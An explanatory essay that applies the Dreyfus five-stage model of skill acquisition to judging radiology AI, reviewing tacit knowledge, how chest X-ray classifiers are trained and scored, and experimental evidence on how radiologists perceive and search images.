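# Judging radiology AI by the Dreyfus model of expertise

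## The five stages, tacit knowledge and radiology AI

The Dreyfus model describes how adults acquire skills in five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed it at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1980. In the model, learners start by following explicit rules. With enough experience, they see what a situation calls for and respond without deliberating. Researchers have since applied the model to student nurses and trainee anaesthetists, among others.

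Radiology AI is software that interprets medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. Radiology has taken up AI on a larger scale than any other branch of medicine. According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology.

Suppose a hospital is considering a program that reads chest X-rays. The vendor has tested it on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with known diagnoses, and it got as many right as a group of radiologists did. The hospital can't tell from this score whether the program can do what an experienced radiologist does, and will keep doing it next year on the hospital's own scanner, or whether its accuracy depends on familiar data or on shortcuts. Shortcuts are cues that go with the right answer in the test images without being signs of the disease, such as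 a mark that the scanner at a tuberculosis clinic leaves on its films. If the program relies on familiar data or shortcuts, its accuracy will collapse when the scanner or the patients change. This is usually called brittle pattern matching.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical case in which an AI tool finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists find 90%. Radiologists will still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses, because the tool and the doctors miss different nodules, a difference that their scores don't show.

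The Dreyfus model could supplement benchmark scores, which measure how often a performer is right, because it classifies performers by how they see a situation and choose what to do.

### From novice to expert

*Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), by the philosopher B. Scot Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus, is the latest full statement of the stages. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), by Stuart Dreyfus, is a shorter summary. Their examples are mostly drivers, chess players, cooks and nurses. The chest X-ray examples that follow were invented to apply the stages to radiology and are not the Dreyfuses' own.

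A **novice** works with context-free features, which are facts that a person can recognise without experience of the field, and with rules that attach an action to them. A learner driver, for example, shifts to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10. A novice reading a chest X-ray might measure the width of the heart shadow and the inside of the chest, each at its widest, and report an enlarged heart if the first figure is more than half the second. The rule fails when something outside it matters. A portable machine at the bedside magnifies the heart, and the heart also looks wider if the patient has not breathed in fully. The novice does not recognise these exceptions, and feels little responsibility for a bad result because the rule can be blamed.

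Even the novice relies on skills learned elsewhere, though. Driving instructors do not explain that what appears in a mirror is behind you, and nobody gives a radiology student a rule for telling a bone from a wire.

An **advanced beginner** has seen enough cases to recognise situational aspects, which are recurring patterns that a teacher can point out and name but cannot define. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of the smell of olive oil starting to burn. On a chest X-ray, it might be the slightly smudged look of the blood vessels when fluid has begun to leak into the lung. A teacher shows the student ten films that have it and ten that do not, and at some point the student sees it. The teacher can now use maxims such as "if the vessels look smudged, check the lung bases for fluid", which are useless to anyone who cannot yet spot the smudge. The advanced beginner has no sense of priority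 and cannot tell whether the heart measurement, the smudge, a skin fold or an old rib fracture matters most, so the work gets harder as the student notices more.

At the **competence** stage, the learner copes with the overload by choosing a perspective, a grasp of the whole situation that makes some of its elements matter and others not. Our competent reader decides to treat the film as a possible case of heart failure, so heart size, vessels and fluid now matter and the old fracture doesn't. No rulebook covers this choice, because there are more kinds of situation than anyone could list. The learner has to choose without knowing whether the perspective will turn out to be right, and therefore feels responsible for the result. Stuart Dreyfus strongly emphasizes this feeling of responsibility, citing Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which trainees who would not take the joy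 and remorse of their work to heart stopped developing and eventually burned out. Many people remain at the competence stage, sticking to the plan they chose after it no longer fits the situation.

A **proficient** radiologist no longer has to choose a perspective. The film simply looks like heart failure, and the relevant parts stand out. The radiologist must still decide what to do, much as a beginner would, by weighing up whether the finding is definite enough to report, whether the patient needs another scan and whether someone should ring the ward. Recognising a situation becomes intuitive before responding to it does, because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it, and learning the results of all those reactions takes longer.

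The **expert** has learned to distinguish, among films that all look like heart failure, those that need an immediate phone call from those that need a line in the report, and the response comes with the recognition. Stuart Dreyfus explains that the brain gradually divides a group of situations that share a perspective into subgroups, each with its own response. To suggest how many subgroups there might be, he uses chess, where an expert player can distinguish roughly 100,000 types of position, by one estimate, and grandmasters can play at five to ten seconds a move with little loss of quality. Experts also switch perspective without stopping to think, which Rousse and Dreyfus call reflexive reorientation. For example, a radiologist reading a white patch as pneumonia notices that the windpipe has shifted towards it, and now sees the patch as a collapsed lobe behind a blocked airway.

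The table in the 2021 chapter summarizes this in four columns. "Components" are the elements of a situation that the performer can perceive, and "commitment" is how involved the performer is.

| Skill level | Components | Perspective | Action | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Advanced beginner | Context-free and situational | None | Analytic | Detached |
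| Competent | Context-free and situational | Chosen | Analytic | Detached choice of what matters and of action; involved in outcome |
| Proficient | Situational and context-free | Experienced | Analytic | Involved experience of what matters; detached choice of action |
| Expert | Situational and context-free | Experienced | Intuitive | Involved |

Two of the columns need care in radiology. "Action" fits driving and nursing better than reading films, where the action is mostly a sentence in a report. This makes the step from proficient to expert harder to observe, because the two stages differ only in how the performer picks an action. "Commitment" raises a more basic difficulty. Rousse and Dreyfus hold that proficiency seems to develop "if, and only if" the learner takes in experience in an involved, emotional way. Read literally, this excludes any system without feelings from the top two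 stages before anyone has tested it. An assessor has to decide early whether emotional involvement is part of expertise or only the way humans acquire it.

### The 1980 report

The stages did not always have these names. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, a report for the US Air Force, listed novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Its table is also built differently. It has four mental functions, each with a primitive and a sophisticated form, and exactly one of them changes at each step:

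- Recollection goes from non-situational to situational at competence.
- Recognition goes from decomposed to holistic at proficiency.
- Decision goes from analytical to intuitive at expertise.
- Awareness goes from monitoring to absorbed at mastery.

The meaning of "competent" in the older literature therefore depends on the date. In 1980 it described someone who recognises situational aspects, later called an advanced beginner, and the model had no stage for deliberately choosing a perspective. "Mastery" then meant a state of absorption that experts occasionally enter, which involved no higher mental capacity. Rousse and Dreyfus treat such absorption as expertise at its most focused and reserve "mastery" for a sixth stage, in which performers hold back from what normally works in order to find something better. One of their examples is Dick Fosbury, who saw that the new foam landing mats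 allowed a high jumper to go over the bar backwards.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus acknowledge in the report that they developed the stages by organising skilled people's descriptions of their own progress, not by running experiments on learners. Their sources were David Sudnow's record of learning to improvise jazz, which they adapted to learning a foreign language; Adriaan de Groot's work on how chess players see the board; and interviews with pilots. They argued that laboratory studies remove the familiarity that skill depends on. They cited research in which judges followed published guidelines when they knew they were in an experiment, but relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers in court.

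The Dreyfus brothers relied on one laboratory result. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To find out whether the rule is true, you must turn over A and 7, but very few people get this right. When psychologists recast the puzzle as postal workers checking whether sealed envelopes carried the right stamp, 22 of 24 people solved it, compared with 7 of the same 24 when the symbols were arbitrary. This is good evidence that people reason better with familiar material, but it does not show that learners pass through five stages or that people at the last stage act without reasoning. How far the evidence on radiologists supports either idea is a separate question.

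### When things are not proceeding normally

The model's best-known claim, from the Dreyfuses' book *Mind Over Machine*, is that when things are "proceeding normally", experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions ...". Rousse and Dreyfus italicise the condition and complain that critics, including Fernand Gobet and Barbara Montero, have attacked a caricature that omits it. The complaint is fair as a reading of the text, though Stuart Dreyfus had not made the condition easy to notice. In his 2004 summary, the word "normally" comes two sentences before the remark that the expert "does not even think".

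The Dreyfus model's claim that experts do not deliberate in normal cases is testable only if someone can sort normal cases from abnormal ones in advance, for instance by how often a radiologist saw similar cases in training. If a case counts as abnormal just because the expert stopped to deliberate, no observation could contradict the claim. An assessor who applies the model to software must also sort the cases in advance.

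Rousse and Dreyfus distinguish two kinds of deliberation that experts use when a situation is not normal. Experts use calculative deliberation when no perspective on the situation occurs to them, or when the one that did occur stops fitting as events unfold. They then apply rules and maxims to separate facts, as people at the lower stages do, and their performance usually suffers for a while. For example, a radiologist who finds a type of implanted device she has never seen before might go over the film region by region and look the device up by comparing its outline with a catalogue.

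In perspectival deliberation, the expert tests an intuition they already have. Sometimes two perspectives occur to the expert at once. They then think through where each would lead, allowing for confidence, risk and urgency, and ask a more experienced colleague if there is time. At other times the expert has one perspective and a vague unease. For example, a film looks like pneumonia, but the edge of the patch is rounder than it should be. The radiologist takes the unease seriously and attends to the edge, which seemed unimportant on the first reading, and may then see the film as showing a tumour.

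Their most dramatic example is a forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949. Wag Dodge, the foreman of a crew of parachuting firefighters, was leading them uphill away from flames that were 200 yards behind and gaining. He told them to drop their tools, lit the tall grass around them, and lay down in the ashes. He lived, and thirteen of his crew died. Rousse and Dreyfus propose that the grass, until then only an obstacle, struck Dodge as possibly relevant, and that attending to it gave him a new perspective on the whole situation. They rely on another scholar's retelling of a book about the fire, so the case is a useful illustration of perspectival deliberation but weak evidence that Dodge engaged in it.

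The distinction lets an assessor look for more than good responses to familiar cases. An expert in this sense also notices, sometimes only as discomfort, when a case is not quite familiar, and then behaves differently.

### Tacit knowledge

The idea that skilled people rely on tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words or rules, runs through the stages. Its classic source is Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from a cyclist who keeps her balance even though she cannot explain how, or has an entirely wrong idea of how.

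Polanyi distinguishes focal knowing, in which we attend to something, from subsidiary knowing, in which we rely on something while attending to something else. A cyclist relies on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride, and we recognise a face by relying on features that we could hardly list. We cannot know something in both ways at once, so a person who attends wholly to the parts of a skill can no longer perform it. Polanyi treats medical diagnosis as a similar skill. Textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance. Such teaching ultimately relies on pointing at examples, and students have to work out what each one is an example of.

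His most relevant illustration is in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and Chalmers (2013) quotes it at length in the philosophy of science textbook *What is this thing called Science?*. A medical student attends a course on diagnosing lung disease from X-rays. He watches shadows on a fluorescent screen in a darkened room while a radiologist comments on them to assistants in technical language. The student can make out the heart and the ribs, with "a few spidery blotches between them", and to him the experts seem to be inventing things. Over some weeks of listening and looking at pictures of different cases, he gradually forgets about the ribs and begins to see the lungs. Eventually he can pick out scars, chronic infections and signs of acute disease, though he still sees only a fraction of what the experts see.

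Chalmers uses the story to argue that two people with the same image on their retinas need not have the same visual experience. The story also closely fits the Dreyfus stages. The student stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, a change of perspective that comes from cases rather than a definition. But the student also depends on an expert, who talks the whole time while the student works to connect the talk with the shadows. *Insights From Michael Polanyi*, an editorial of January 2026, makes the same point about medical schools. It argues that tacit knowledge passes from teacher to learner through trust and long personal contact, and that the spread of digital and AI-based teaching puts that contact at risk.

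Polanyi and the Dreyfuses broadly agree, but their views differ. Polanyi thinks all knowing has a tacit element, including the novice's. He also thinks that taking a skill apart can deepen it if the learner then puts it back together, whereas the Dreyfuses tend to describe rules as something the learner must let go. One of his examples shows that people can have knowledge they cannot state without being experts. Psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but when asked which syllables preceded it, they picked the wrong ones.

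### How radiology AI learns

The most common kind of radiology AI is a classifier, a program that assigns an image to categories such as "enlarged heart" or "no enlarged heart". It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) describe building one in Thailand for nine chest conditions. Half of them work for Perceptra, the company behind the product.

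They began with 874,858 chest X-rays from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, each with a radiologist's written report. A language program turned the reports into yes-or-no labels for each condition, and radiologists reviewed and corrected the labels. Training then repeats a simple cycle. The network receives an image as a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 brightness values and returns, for each condition, a score *p* between 0 and 1. A formula compares the score with the label *y*, which is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is not:

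cost = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

For a film that shows the disease, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training shifts every weight slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next batch of films. This developer went through the whole training set ten times. The team then chose a threshold for each condition, and the model flags any film that scores above it.

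Nobody writes down what a collapsed lung looks like, and in this system nobody marked where the disease was on the training films. The network gets the image and the label, and it can use any pattern in the pixels that reduces its training error, whether that is the edge of the collapsed lung or the drain a doctor has already inserted to treat it. Polanyi's student also learned from examples without a complete set of rules, but he had the radiologist's commentary and a lifetime's familiarity with human bodies. The Dreyfuses themselves considered whether learning without stated rules brings a network any closer to the expert.

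The labels deserve as much scrutiny as the network. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) describes how CheXpert, a widely used public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, got its labels for 14 categories from a rule-based program that searched the written reports. The reference standard, meaning the diagnosis that counts as correct in a test, is only as good as the procedure that produced it. If the same kind of program also labels the test images, a high score partly measures agreement with that program. The Thai team had radiologists confirm every label in its test sets.

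Google's MedGemma, by contrast, is a general image-and-text model that builds on a general-purpose language model, Gemma 3 (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). An image encoder with 400 million weights converts the picture into numbers that the language model can process alongside words, and the model answers in text. A user can ask for a full report, ask whether the left lung has collapsed, or ask a question with no image at all. Developers train models of this kind on large collections of clinical text and images, such as MIMIC-CXR, which pairs 227,827 imaging studies from a Boston hospital with the radiologists' reports.

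This makes them more flexible and harder to score. A classifier gives a number for each condition, which a tester can compare directly with a label. When the output is a paragraph of prose, a person or another program must first decide which findings it contains. Some of these models, such as NV-Reason, also write out a chain of reasoning before the report. The chain reads like deliberation in the Dreyfuses' sense, but its form is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

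### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of all test cases that a system gets right, is nearly useless for rare diseases. Only 472 of the 874,858 Thai films showed a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, so a program that never reported one would be 99.95% accurate on that collection. Testers therefore separately measure sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears.

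In the in-house test by Chamveha and colleagues, the system detected enlarged hearts with a sensitivity of 89.48%, a specificity of 98.46% and an accuracy of 95.69%. The test set held 5,019 films with an enlarged heart and 11,242 normal films, so the system caught 4,491 enlarged hearts and missed 528, and it cleared 11,069 normal films and raised 173 false alarms. These counts give exactly the published accuracy. But the full test set had 19,871 films, and including the rest, which showed other diseases, would have given an accuracy of 96.2% at the same sensitivity and specificity. The figures for the other common conditions follow the same pattern. The developers seem to have scored each disease against healthy chests only, leaving out the harder job of telling it from other diseases. A buyer would therefore be wrong to expect 98% specificity on a ward full of sick people.

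Both figures depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the system catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A system that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

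A system's AUC can stay the same even when it stops detecting disease at a fixed threshold. Suppose two diseased films score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased film scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy film, so the AUC is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the system catches one of the two diseased films. If another hospital's scanner halves every score, the order and the AUC don't change, but the system catches neither diseased film because no score reaches 0.5.

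Chamveha and colleagues invoke this effect to explain their results at 13 other Thai hospitals. Mean AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.970 and mean sensitivity from 92% to 82%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, sensitivity fell from 91% to 67%. They attribute the fall in sensitivity to where the fixed threshold lands among the new scores, not to the system becoming worse at separating sick from healthy patients. The threshold can explain only part of the fall. Sliding a threshold along an unchanged curve trades sensitivity for specificity, so when one falls the other should rise. Here mean specificity also fell, from 98.6% to 95.9%, and both measures dropped for all nine conditions. The change in AUC looks small because the scale is compressed near the top, but the share of sick and healthy pairs ranked in the wrong order rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3%. The estimates for atelectasis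 are rough, since they rest on 118 cases.

AUC also depends on both the system and the test set. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a classifier with the same basic network design as the Thai system, DenseNet-121, trained on a large American collection. It reached an AUC of 0.847 across 14 findings at its own training hospital. The Thai system, which reached 0.994, had other components, more films, better-checked labels and probably an easier comparison group. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much each difference contributed to the gap.

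A claim that a system "matches radiologists" may rest on none of these measures. Chamveha and colleagues report that their system agreed with radiologists on 93.6% of the in-house films. The findings matched completely on 79%. The rest were partial matches and cases in which the system flagged something but the radiologist had to add more. A film on which the system reported an enlarged heart but missed tuberculosis would therefore count as agreement.

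## Do human radiologists become intuitive experts?

Before judging software by the Dreyfus model, an assessor should know whether the model fits radiologists. The Dreyfuses based it mainly on the experience of a jazz pianist, aircraft pilots and chess players. Experiments by psychologists and radiologists since the 1970s largely support its claim that experts recognise a whole situation at once. They give much less support to its five stages, or to the idea that experts do not reason in ordinary cases.

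### The evidence behind the model

Experienced pilots told the Dreyfuses that they had stopped feeling that they were flying an aeroplane and felt instead that they themselves were flying. When they suddenly reflected on what they were doing, they flew worse and had the disconcerting sense of operating a complicated machine. Such reports are good evidence of what expert flying feels like, but weaker evidence that experts use no rules. If skilled people cannot describe what they rely on, as Polanyi's cyclist cannot say how she keeps her balance, they cannot reliably report that it includes no rules.

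The Dreyfuses' evidence from chess is closer to a measurement. *Mind Over Machine* describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still outplayed his opponent. The Dreyfuses inferred that his moves did not come from analysis, since the adding kept his analytical mind busy. The design is clever, but one player beating a weaker opponent is limited evidence for a general theory.

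Dreyfus and Dreyfus took their distrust of laboratory experiments from the Gestalt psychologists and the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, subjects facing an unfamiliar task have to build their responses from separate elements, and experimenters wrongly conclude that all perception works that way. Besides the card puzzle, the Dreyfuses cited with approval Schneider and Shiffrin's experiments on simple search tasks, in which people began slowly and with effort but became fast and automatic once the same situation repeatedly required the same response.

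The objection works well against experiments with arbitrary symbols, but it is weaker when radiologists look at real X-rays on a screen, because that is their job. The experiments on brief glimpses were still somewhat artificial, since about half the images were abnormal, far more than in screening, and no patient's treatment depended on the answer.

### A fifth of a second

In 1975 Harold Kundel, a radiologist, and Calvin Nodine, a psychologist, published *Interpreting Chest Radiographs Without Visual Search*. They showed ten radiologists ten normal and ten abnormal chest films, both for 0.2 seconds and for as long as the radiologists liked. The radiologists recognised 70% of the abnormal films in 0.2 seconds, which is too short for the eyes to search, and 97% with unlimited time.

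The 70% means little without the number of false alarms, since someone who calls every film abnormal will recognise all the abnormal ones. Psychologists combine the two in a measure written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Someone with a d′ of 1 who is equally prone to misses and false alarms gets 69% of cases right. Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) put the performance of the 1975 radiologists at a d′ of 1 in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*. With a sensitivity of 70%, this implies they called about 32% of the normal films abnormal.

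Kundel and Nodine had no untrained comparison group, so their result could not show that the ability is learned. Bilalić and colleagues tested 16 radiologists from the university hospital in Tübingen, who had each read more than 10,000 X-rays, and 18 final-year medical students. Each film appeared for 200 or 500 milliseconds, either upright or upside down. The researchers took the idea of turning the films from studies of faces, which people recognise much less well upside down. Psychologists usually take this as a sign that we see a face as a whole and not feature by feature.

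The students were guessing in every condition, while the radiologists always beat chance but did clearly better with upright films. The extra 300 milliseconds helped the radiologists only with upright films, raising their d′ to about 1.5. Since an upside-down film contains the same shadows, the radiologists must have learned something about how the parts of a chest normally lie in relation to one another. This is good evidence for the holistic recognition that the Dreyfuses attribute to proficient and expert performers.

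In a second experiment with nearly the same people, a small star marked a spot on the screen for a second before the film appeared, and they had to say whether the tissue there contained a nodule, a small round growth. The radiologists again beat the students, but by a d′ of about 0.6, compared with about 1 for whole films. Neither turning the film nor showing it for longer made a difference, and the students did better than chance. Judging an isolated nodule therefore seems to be a different, simpler skill than judging a whole chest.

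The films in the 200-millisecond and 500-millisecond conditions were different, so the improvement with time may partly reflect easier films. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of turning a film may show only that radiologists are used to one orientation. The students did too poorly on the whole-film task to show how the ability develops.

### A feeling with no location

A study of mammograms, X-rays of the breast, had a stranger result. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested 49 breast radiologists, most with many years of practice, in four experiments. They saw each image for half a second. The images came from 120 pairs of mammograms, half of them from women with subtle cancers. In three of the experiments, the radiologists then saw only an outline of the breast, clicked where an abnormality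 seemed most likely, and rated the case from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 100 (clearly normal).

The radiologists' d′ was around 1, but they could not say where the cancer was. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed on the right region, compared with 18% expected from random clicking. They also identified cancer cases better than chance when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one.

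In the last experiment, Evans and colleagues cut out small patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. Even patches with no visible cancer gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40 if they came from a woman who had cancer elsewhere. If the signals in the patches are independent, d′ grows with the square root of the number of patches, so eight patches would give a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.1, close to what the radiologists achieved with a whole image. The signal therefore seems to spread through the tissue like a texture. It is mostly in the fine detail, because removing that detail lowered d′ from 1.06 to 0.26. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to 23 radiologists, who looked at earlier mammograms of women diagnosed with cancer only at a later screening.

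The ability is learned, since people without the training perform at chance. The breast radiologists felt that something was wrong, though nothing in particular stood out. This feeling is closer to the vague unease that Rousse and Dreyfus say can prompt an expert to look again, and is not quite what the Dreyfuses mean by a perspective.

Radiologists' ability to spot cancer at a glimpse is also easy to overrate. According to *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (BWH Bulletin, 2016), an article from the Boston hospital where one of the scientists worked, radiologists could identify abnormal mammograms "about 75 percent of the time". At a d′ of 1, that detection rate implies false alarms for about 37% of healthy women. About three of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so a radiologist working by glimpse alone would find about two of them and wrongly flag about 370 healthy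 women. Evans and colleagues say clearly that no one should diagnose this way.

### The search that follows

Radiologists normally take much longer than half a second, and the extra time helps. Kundel and Nodine's readers improved from 70% to 97% with more time. In *Lung lesions* (1988), an experiment on viewing time and lung cancer, radiologists caught many obvious cancers at a glance, but detection fell considerably when they had less than four seconds. Even with unlimited time, and at a false-alarm rate of 20%, they missed 26% of subtle cancers.

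Kundel and Nodine concluded that reading begins with a global impression, which then directs the eyes to places that need checking. In their later model, as described in *A time slice analysis of dentistry students’ visual search strategies*, the reader forms the global impression, scans for suspicious areas with short glances, examines each anomaly with longer ones, and then returns to the anomalies to decide on them. Eye-tracking supports the first steps. In one experiment by Kundel's group, radiologists' eyes landed on two-thirds of the cancers in a set of mammograms within a second.

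Researchers disagree about what happens in that second. Radiologists may form the global impression by taking in the whole image at once, or their attention may move around the image faster than their eyes can follow, so that the first eye movement only confirms what attention has already found. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019), a review of the field, allows for both explanations. If attention does move this way, some of what looks like recognition at a glance is a very quick search.

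*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of lung cancer detection, reports that in the first ten seconds with a chest film, human readers covered about as much of it, and found about as many nodules, as a computer program that looked at random places. This fits badly with the idea that a global impression guides the eye. Perhaps nodules are too small and too uniform to show up in the overall impression. That would agree with the Tübingen experiment, where turning the film upside down had no effect on judging nodules.

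A search routine does not make up for lacking an expert's impression of a film. Many radiology teachers tell students to inspect films in a fixed order. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (2019) describes a study in which students with this training looked at more of each chest film than untrained students but interpreted the films no better. The Dreyfuses would have expected this, because in their account rules get a novice started but only experience with cases produces skill.

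The best evidence on what radiologists think during the slower phase comes from a University of Pittsburgh group, led by the psychologist Alan Lesgold, that compared trainees with experienced radiologists. *Radiological Expertise and Its Acquisition* (Lesgold, Glaser and colleagues, 1984), an early summary, lists the group's findings without giving numbers. Some of the findings fit the Dreyfus model. Experts' perception was more automatic and coped with normal variations in anatomy, and novices were more likely to stick to a bad interpretation when the patient's history contradicted it.

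Other findings on the list are harder to reconcile with the idea that experts just do what normally works. Lesgold and colleagues found that experts build a detailed mental picture of the body that produced the image, using a theory of how disease disturbs the body's structures and how those structures project onto film. Experts also noticed early what conditions a correct diagnosis would have to meet, and put off deciding until they had to. This is a kind of planning, perhaps rapid and partly unconscious, but it uses the theoretical knowledge that the Dreyfuses say intuition gradually replaces.

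### What experts fail to see

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, a well-known experiment on what radiologists overlook. They asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five lung scans, each a stack of 100 to 500 images. The last scan contained a dark picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. Those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of them looked straight at it.

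The radiologists did slightly better at noticing the gorilla than 25 untrained people given the same task, none of whom saw it, and much better at finding nodules (55% compared with 12%). Missing the gorilla is also consistent with the Dreyfus model, in which a perspective works by letting irrelevant things recede, and a gorilla is irrelevant to a search for nodules. Rousse and Dreyfus also describe "tunnel vision", in which performers stay stuck in one perspective and do not recognise another that would explain events better.

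A later experiment used a medically relevant abnormality instead of a gorilla. In *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021), Lauren Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to check lung scans for lung cancer. The last scan showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, and 66% of the radiologists did not report it. When another 30 radiologists checked the same scan for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass. Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss the mass.

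This is a problem for the Dreyfuses' idea that experts sense when something at the margin does not fit. Most of these radiologists did not, and years of practice did not help, though a change in the instructions did. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found only five radiology papers on the effect, so the size of the problem in daily work is uncertain. Hospital radiologists usually know that they should report everything important, which brings them closer to the group that missed 3%.

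### Are there five stages?

The experiments compare groups, usually radiologists with students or trainees. A difference between two groups fits a five-stage theory, a three-stage theory and a smooth curve equally well. To support the Dreyfus model specifically, researchers would have to follow trainees over time and see abilities appear in the predicted order: recognizing situational aspects, then choosing a perspective, then having a perspective simply occur to them, and finally responding intuitively.

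Lesgold's group came nearest to this, and found that performance did not always improve with training. *Expertise in a Complex Skill* (1988), a longer report on their research, describes films on which third- and fourth-year trainees did worse than first- and second-year trainees. The group's explanation was that beginners can read some films correctly from surface appearance alone, while trainees who have begun to reason about causes sometimes reject the right answer. Experts, on this account, have learned to combine appearance with causal reasoning.

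The Dreyfuses say that the work feels harder in the middle of training, but not that people get more answers wrong. Their model therefore did not predict the dip in accuracy, though one could add the dip afterwards.

Psychologists have other theories of expertise that don't need stages. The main critics are Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy, who compared three theories in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009). They agree with the Dreyfuses that experts have intuitions that come quickly and through perception. But they think that the Dreyfuses offer no real mechanism, and that the evidence for separate stages is poor. In their own theory, an expert gradually stores a very large number of patterns, some of which contain slots for details that vary. A pattern can include a suggested action or an emotion, so recognising it brings a response to mind. Skill would then grow steadily as the expert stores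 more patterns.

Their other main objection is that experts search. Adriaan de Groot, whose work on chess the Dreyfuses cite, had players think aloud while they chose a move, and his grandmasters tried out sequences of moves in their heads. In *Adaptive Expert Decision Making* (2004), Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet found that stronger players looked further ahead than weaker ones when the position was complicated enough to need it. In a 2003 paper, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to check grandmasters' games and found more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones. This weakens the Dreyfuses' remark that grandmasters can play at five to ten seconds a move with little loss of quality. The comparable result in radiology is the improvement from 70% to 97%.

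Adolfo Peña, a physician, raised a different worry in *The Dreyfus Model of Clinical Problem-Solving Skills Acquisition* (2010). He argued that medical educators had adopted the model almost without debate, although it was based on skills such as driving and chess. "Clinical skill" covers very different things, from feeling an abdomen to weighing the results of five tests, and it is unclear which of them the model explains. Doctors also move constantly between knowledge they can state and knowledge they cannot. Peña accepted that the model might account for some skills, but thought the claim that experts work from intuition rather than reason needed much more scrutiny.

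The philosopher Giulia Lanzirotti (2025), in *Diagnosing intuition*, makes a related point from within phenomenology, the Dreyfuses' own tradition. She credits Hubert Dreyfus with showing that intuition is a learned and constant part of skilled work. But she objects that he separates skilled coping from concepts and judgement, when the rules and theory that clinicians once learned help to shape what they now see. Lesgold's radiologists, whose perception drew on a theory of disease, are a good example. If she is right, an observer could not cleanly separate the fast and slow parts of reading a film into two kinds of performance.

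Gloria Dall'Alba and Jörgen Sandberg argued in *Unveiling Professional Development* (2006) that stage models obscure a second dimension, a professional's understanding of what the work is. Of two radiologists with the same years of practice, one might see the job as finding every abnormality on the film, and the other as answering the referring doctor's question. They would write different reports on the same film without either being at a higher stage.

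Nodine and Mello-Thoms (2000), in *The Nature of Expertise in Radiology*, define an expert by "consistent and reliably accurate diagnostic performance" rather than by stages. They attribute expertise to the number of cases read and to what they call talent, because radiologists who have read similar numbers of images can perform very differently. Finishing training is not enough, since residents at the end of theirs scored well below the average of a national sample of American radiologists on screening mammograms.

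### The reply to the critics

Rousse and Dreyfus answer the charge that experts search and calculate by pointing to their condition that things must be "proceeding normally". An expert may move up and down the stages within one performance, and many changes can cause this. A musician used to small clubs may need a conscious rule about amplifier feedback in a large hall, and a tennis player has to adjust when rackets get bigger. Rousse and Dreyfus also reject a charge of inconsistency from Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain, who had noted the Dreyfuses' admission that a situation seldom matches past experience exactly. Rousse and Dreyfus call this a feature of the model, because it lets them explain the whole range of skilled action.

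The admission makes the claim harder to refute. If few situations are exactly like earlier ones, a chess player who thinks for 20 minutes fits the model as well as one who moves immediately, unless someone has decided beforehand which situations are normal.

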